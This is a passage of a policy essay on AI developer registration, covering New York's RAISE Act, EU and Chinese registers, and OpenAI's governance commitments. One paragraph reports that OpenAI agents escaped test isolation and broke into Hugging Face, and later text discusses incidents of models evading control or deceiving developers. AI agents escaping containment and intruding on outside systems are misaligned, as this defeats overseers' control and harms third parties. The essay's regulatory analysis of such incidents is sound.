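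Musk called the result a technicality and said the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity". OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, called the lawsuit an after-the-fact contrivance and an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

Musk said he would appeal. Other parts of the case were unfinished, so on 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment that would let him appeal immediately. When Mondaq's Chinese-language commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) reviewed the case later that year, she had not granted the request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In July she sent the whole dispute to a mediator, including Musk's competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for harassment (NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*). xAI also filed an appeal that summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

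Time limits on lawsuits make it harder to enforce a purpose that an organisation abandons gradually. OpenAI dropped its passage on openness in 2018, created the subsidiary in 2019 and licensed a model exclusively to Microsoft in 2020. A donor would have had little to complain about after the first change, but risked missing the deadline by waiting until the pattern was clear.

### One purpose, opposite policies

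Even a plaintiff who sued in time would have had to establish what OpenAI's purpose required. A company that wants AGI to benefit all of humanity could publish its models so that no single company controls them, or keep them secret so that criminals cannot use them. It could release a medical model early to help patients sooner, or hold it back for another year of safety tests.

The dispute over the restructuring followed this pattern. OpenAI argued that a company able to attract investors would advance its mission. Not For Private Gain argued that weaker nonprofit control threatened the same mission, which it read as making sure AGI went well, whoever built it. The OpenAI Charter supports that reading, since in it OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI might therefore sometimes serve its purpose best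 by giving up its own attempt to build AGI.

Observation alone cannot settle such arguments. To show that a decision harmed humanity overall, a critic would have to estimate what would have happened otherwise and weigh some people's gains against others' losses. The purpose also sets no date for judging the results. An activities test like the one New Zealand applies to charities could catch directors who took the Foundation's money for themselves, but almost anything an AI company normally does could pass as a way of benefiting humanity.

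Some of the 2025 commitments are far easier to test. By 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring, the Foundation had to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. Anyone with both lists of directors can compare them to check this.

| Commitment | Who can check it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two directors on the Foundation's board only, within a year | Anyone | The two lists of directors |
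| A public report at least once a year | Anyone | Whether the report appeared |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | California's attorney general | The dates of the notice and the Foundation's consent |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | A court, with difficulty | Minutes, emails and testimony |
| AGI benefits all of humanity | Nobody conclusively | No agreed measure |

The commitments that are easiest to check are the least connected to OpenAI's purpose. Two separate directors might approve everything the company wants, and an annual report might list only successes. OpenAI could meet every deadline and still release a dangerous model. If it promised to publish the Safety and Security Committee's decision and the supporting test results before each release, that promise would be nearly as easy to check, and the published material would reveal more about safety. Some newer laws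 similarly require developers to follow their published safety frameworks.

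## Registers of AI developers in New York, the European Union and China

From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the largest AI developers to register with the state, publish a safety framework and follow it. The registration form covers a developer's names, addresses and owners, but not its purpose. The European Union and China do ask about purposes, though mostly those of a particular model or product.

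### Who has to register in New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained one, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute.

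The count includes later training as well as the original run. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to improve it. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model crosses the threshold even though neither stage would alone.

Only large frontier developers have to register. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Its affiliates are the people and companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. A developer whose combined revenues first pass $500 million in 2027 therefore becomes large in 2028.

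The Act counts a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person, which addresses one way round these thresholds. If ten companies rented chips separately and shared a single training run, as in the earlier example, New York could treat them as one developer, but only after finding out that they were working together.

Companies that only use other developers' models, or build products on them, are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* explains. The Act also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in New York. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

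### What the registration form covers

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out what a developer must file:

- its identity and every name under which it does business;
- its principal address and the address of each office in New York;
- its owners above certain thresholds;
- three people whom officials can contact.

A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. This is much stricter than the British companies register, which generally covers only holdings above 25%. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list includes only owners of 50% or more, so it will be empty for many such companies. American securities law separately requires investors to disclose stakes above 5% in listed companies.

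A private company's list can also be empty. Twenty-one investors with equal stakes would each own about 4.8%. If one person secretly held all 21 stakes through nominees, the developer would have to name him, but a reader could not tell from the form alone that his name was missing.

The developer must renew its filing every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The Act keeps the contacts' details off this list but does not specify whether the list should include the owners.

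Developers do not have to state their purposes on the form, so OpenAI could complete it without mentioning the purpose in its certificate of incorporation. However, the office can require further information, so it could ask for a statement of purpose without a new law.

A developer that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, risks a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company that has to register. If a large developer fails to send a required document, which may include its registration, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first version of the Act set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

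The Act also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in New York without a current filing, but it does not specify how the state would stop one that did. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that a state spokesperson had declined to give details of how New York would act against companies that failed to register.

### Intended uses and internal risks

Other documents give indirect information about a developer's purposes. Any frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, including the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information if it explains why, but must keep the unredacted report for five years.

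An intended use describes a model rather than the organisation that made it. A developer might truthfully give a chatbot's intended use as "writing, programming, research and conversation", which rules out very little. The rubber company's objects clause in *Cotman v Brougham* was similarly broad. A report on a specialised model could be more informative, because outsiders could compare the model's stated use with the way the developer advertises it.

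A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to other people, unless the main purpose is to develop or test it. A model that the company keeps for itself therefore needs no transparency report. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, escaped their isolation during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

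Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of "catastrophic risk" from internal use of these models. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

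The state's guidance gives developers 30 days after the end of each quarter to submit their summaries, according to The National Law Review, so those for the first quarter of 2027 should arrive by 30 April. The summaries are confidential and exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law. They concern risks, and developers need not explain in them what they want the model for, so a company designing drugs and one trading shares for its own profit could submit much the same summary.

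Large developers must also publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how they identify dangerous capabilities, when they apply safeguards, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The attorney general can sue a developer that does not follow its framework. This is the closest the Act comes to an activities test, since it means comparing what a company does with what it has promised.

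It also gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to testing every model for help with biological weapons before release breaches its framework if it releases one untested model, whereas almost any test might satisfy a commitment to "appropriate" testing. Company lawyers responded to the *ultra vires* rule with similarly loose wording. However, the Act requires the framework to describe each subject "in detail", so a very vague one might itself break the law.

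### The new office and its portal

Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the portal as part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department told large developers to register by 1 January 2027. Press reports said OpenAI and Anthropic would have to register, but this does not show that either had filed. The state does not have to publish a list of registered developers until the Act takes effect.

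According to the state's guidance, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts that make it reasonable to believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can report suspected incidents too.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights or the developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, so if it had happened in 2027, OpenAI's duty to report it might have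 depended on whether the agents' behaviour counted as this kind of deception.

DIGIT is still small. Hochul appointed its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026 to help run the Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the law, according to Finance.ua.

### What New York can inspect

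The Act does not expressly let DIGIT enter a developer's premises, test an unreleased model or demand internal records. The office can make rules that require more reporting, but developers would write those reports themselves. Developers must keep the unredacted versions of what they publish, though no clause requires them to show these to the state.

According to the law firm's summary in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the first version of the RAISE Act gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols and required an independent audit every year. The final version contains neither provision.

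The attorney general has other ways to get documents. An older New York law lets her issue subpoenas when she investigates repeated fraud or illegality in business. If she sues a developer, she can demand its records through ordinary civil litigation. Both usually begin with a suspicion about a developer, and the state has no routine inspections that would raise one.

Insiders might supply them. In September 2026 the attorney general, Letitia James, asked people who work at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal (Mondaq, *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*). On 17 November she announced a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). The unit was still hiring lawyers ten days later (The Legal 500, *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit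 Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States*, 2026). But Morrison Foerster note that the Act does not protect whistleblowers, unlike California's similar law, SB 53. Without that protection, employees who might lose their jobs have less reason to come forward.

New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. More than 80 scientists will contribute. Hochul said that "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word". However, Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. It may find that a released chatbot is more dangerous than its maker claimed, but it has no access to unreleased models.

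### Three invented applicants

The table applies the Act to three imaginary organisations. Each trains a model in New York using more than 10^26 operations. The first is a well-known laboratory with $5 billion in revenue. The second has no revenue, but its parent company earns $2 billion from other businesses. The third is a new company with independent investors, no revenue and no affiliates, and it never lets anyone else use its model.

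| Duty | Known laboratory | Affiliate with no revenue | New company that never deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and list owners | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish intended uses | On deployment | On deployment | No |
| Submit summaries of internal risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
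| Pay the Act's civil penalties for violations | Yes | Yes | No |

The laboratory is the easiest case. The state, the laboratory's customers and the press already know that it exists, so registration mainly adds a list of owners, some contacts and a statement that the state can use against it. Officials will probably learn more from the framework and the internal summaries than from the registration form.

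The affiliate has the same duties as the laboratory, because its parent's $2 billion counts towards the threshold. A rich company therefore cannot avoid registering simply by moving its training into a subsidiary with no sales, but it might by hiding its control of the subsidiary. If nominees held the shares, the affiliate would look like an independent company with no revenue and would not file. The ownership list would not reveal the parent's control, because only developers that admit to being large have to supply one.

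At the prices assumed earlier, the new company's training run would cost about $139 million. Money from investors is not revenue, so the company is still not a large developer. It must report critical safety incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the Act provides no penalty for breaking either rule because the penalties clause applies only to large developers. Davis Polk (2026) also describes civil enforcement as limited to large developers.

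The state also has no routine way to learn that this company exists. The company's chip supplier, cloud provider, power company or employees might know, but none of them has to tell DIGIT. If the company trained and ran its model entirely in Texas, the Act would not apply to it.

The first version measured developers' size by their spending on computing, and the company's $139 million would have exceeded its $100 million threshold. But according to the same law firm's summary, it covered only developers that made their models available to New Yorkers, so it still would not have applied to this company. New York could close the gap by requiring a short notice from anyone who starts a training run above 10^26 operations in the state, whatever their revenue. Few organisations can afford such a run, so few would have to send a notice. A company intent on secrecy might still not send one, but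 officials who found the run could penalise the company for the missing notice without having to prove what the model was for.

### Two European lists

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats large models and risky uses separately. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The Act sets no revenue threshold for this duty, so a new company that has sold nothing must still notify the Commission if it intends to put the model on the European market.

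The notification concerns the model's size and risk. The provider describes the model's purpose in the technical documentation, which must set out the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of systems that can include it. The Commission can demand to see this description.

A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if the provider should have reported it but did not. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself and, if necessary, access their source code. It can fine providers, including for misleading answers, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

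The other European list is a database of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants or that banks use to judge whether somebody can repay a loan. The provider must declare the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this purpose by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents, so an official can compare them with the entry. If a company registers a program for scheduling interviews but advertises that the program picks the best candidates, its advertising contradicts its public entry.

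Nobody has to approve the entry before it appears. The provider assesses its own compliance for most of these systems, and national authorities can investigate afterwards. The public can search most entries, but those on policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section.

A provider can claim that a system in one of these fields is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow clerical task, but it must still register the system and give its reason. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement in November 2025 to save companies paperwork, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments kept it when they agreed amendments in 2026. The requirement is worth keeping because it creates a record of the reason a company gave, even if the company misdescribed its product to avoid the stricter rules.

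The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most of these uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, so the database has no record of refusals or proven false entries by which to judge it. The public also may not learn of a false notification about a large model unless the Commission publishes a decision on it, because the Act protects the confidential information that providers submit.

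### China's algorithm and generative-AI filings

China has collected such declarations for longer. Since March 2022 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required companies to file details of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launch, a company must submit its name, the algorithm's type and field of use, and a self-assessment. The regulator publishes a summary of each accepted filing, including how the algorithm works and what it is for.

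China's rules of August 2023 extended these filings to generative AI services offered to the public with the same potential influence, and required a security assessment. In practice, a company needs official clearance before it launches a chatbot, and officials test the chatbot themselves. Under a technical standard of February 2024, companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. They also had to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The standard's first category of unacceptable content was anything contrary to "core socialist values".

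Chinese officials examine how a product behaves, which neither New York's registration nor the European database requires anyone to do at filing. But they mainly test for forbidden speech, so a chatbot that avoids politics can pass even if its maker has been dishonest about its purpose. China has used registration to control expression, as Hong Kong did when it struck off the Alliance, and a government that copied the tests could easily adopt that aim too.

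The regulator had published 302 accepted services by the end of 2024, but it does not publish refusals, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that an AI company in Hangzhou had failed on its first attempt and received no clear explanation. The company asked other companies what to change and passed on its second attempt, after a process that took months.

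If a company files false information about an algorithm, the Chinese regulator can cancel the filing and, in serious cases, fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). Published enforcement has focused more on services that never filed or that offered banned functions. In June 2025 the regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against these and other abuses. That figure doesn't show how many companies, if any, had lied about a product's purpose.

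| Register | Purpose declared | Who checks it first |
|---|---|---|
| New York, large developers | None | Nobody, as the form does not ask |
| EU, models above 10^25 operations | The model's intended tasks, in its technical documentation | The provider, though the Commission can demand the documentation |
| EU, high-risk systems | Each system's intended purpose | Usually the provider itself |
| China, algorithms and generative AI | The purpose of each algorithm or service | The internet regulator |

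The third applicant in the earlier example would have little trouble in New York, the European Union or China. China's generative-AI rules exempt organisations that do not offer a service to the public there. The European rules on large models generally apply when a company puts a model on the European market. A company that trains a very large model and uses it only for private research can therefore stay out of both systems without lying.

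### Model registries and outside audits

Some earlier proposals would have registered models, not companies. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) called for an American register in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and colleagues (2024) proposed a fuller design in *AI Model Registries*. Developers would tell the government about each model's architecture, size, training compute and training data.

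The 2024 proposal relied mainly on customers to enforce registration. The law would bar other businesses from using unregistered models, with fines as a secondary sanction. A developer that earns its money by selling access would lose far more from this ban than from a fine of $1,000 a day, but the ban would not affect a developer that wanted no customers. The law could also cover that developer if it required cloud companies to see a registration before renting out enough chips for a frontier training run, unless the developer owned its chips.

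Illinois's law, SB 315, resembles New York's and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it requires independent audits of compliance, beginning in 2028. An auditor with access to a developer's test results and emails could establish whether the developer had run the tests it promised in its framework.

An audit's usefulness will depend on what the auditor is allowed to see and, as the alleged "friendly" audit in the Super Micro case suggests, on who chooses the auditor. An auditor also cannot check a model the company has not declared unless the audit also covers the company's chips and cloud bills.

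States could learn more by sharing the confidential reports they receive, and Narayan proposes that they do so through a platform that financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act permits this by letting New York's office pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies.

### Objections to the New York law

Developers complain of having to satisfy several states at once. New York gives them 72 hours to report an incident, California gives them 15 days, and Illinois also requires audits. Hochul replied, in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, that New York and California had created a "unified benchmark". Her claim is well supported for the documents, since Morrison Foerster found that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A developer can also satisfy New York with the model documentation it already publishes,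 if that contains the right information.

Registration is cheap for companies of this size. Large developers must fund the office that oversees them, but if five shared its $10.4 million budget equally, each would pay about $2.1 million, less than 0.5 per cent of its revenue. Complaints about the 72-hour deadline are more reasonable, because engineers may still be trying to contain an incident when the report is due. The Act lets developers send a short statement first and amend it later.

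Another objection is that the Act compels speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, although courts usually let it require businesses to disclose plain facts about themselves. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social-media companies report how they defined terms such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought those reports would force companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. AI developers could argue that catastrophic risk is just as controversial.

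New York would answer that developers choose their own methods and thresholds, and that the state does not tell them what to conclude. This argument is strongest for the registration form. A developer's address and owners are facts, and the state asks every large developer the same neutral questions, so the form avoids the self-incrimination problem that defeated the American register of communists. The safety framework is more open to challenge because it requires a developer to explain which dangers it takes seriously.

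The federal government may also try to override the law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, on the grounds that they interfere with interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. The order also threatened to withhold federal money from states with burdensome rules. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* explains that such an order lacks the pre-emptive force of an act of Congress, but Davis Wright Tremaine consider New York's and California's laws prime targets.

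The Act lets New York accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict and developers send the state copies of their reports. Crowell & Moring reported in November 2026 that the incoming majorities in Congress had promised legislation on AI. A national register would cover the company training models in Texas that New York cannot reach. But if Congress banned the state laws without replacing them, New York would lose its register before anyone had learned much from it.
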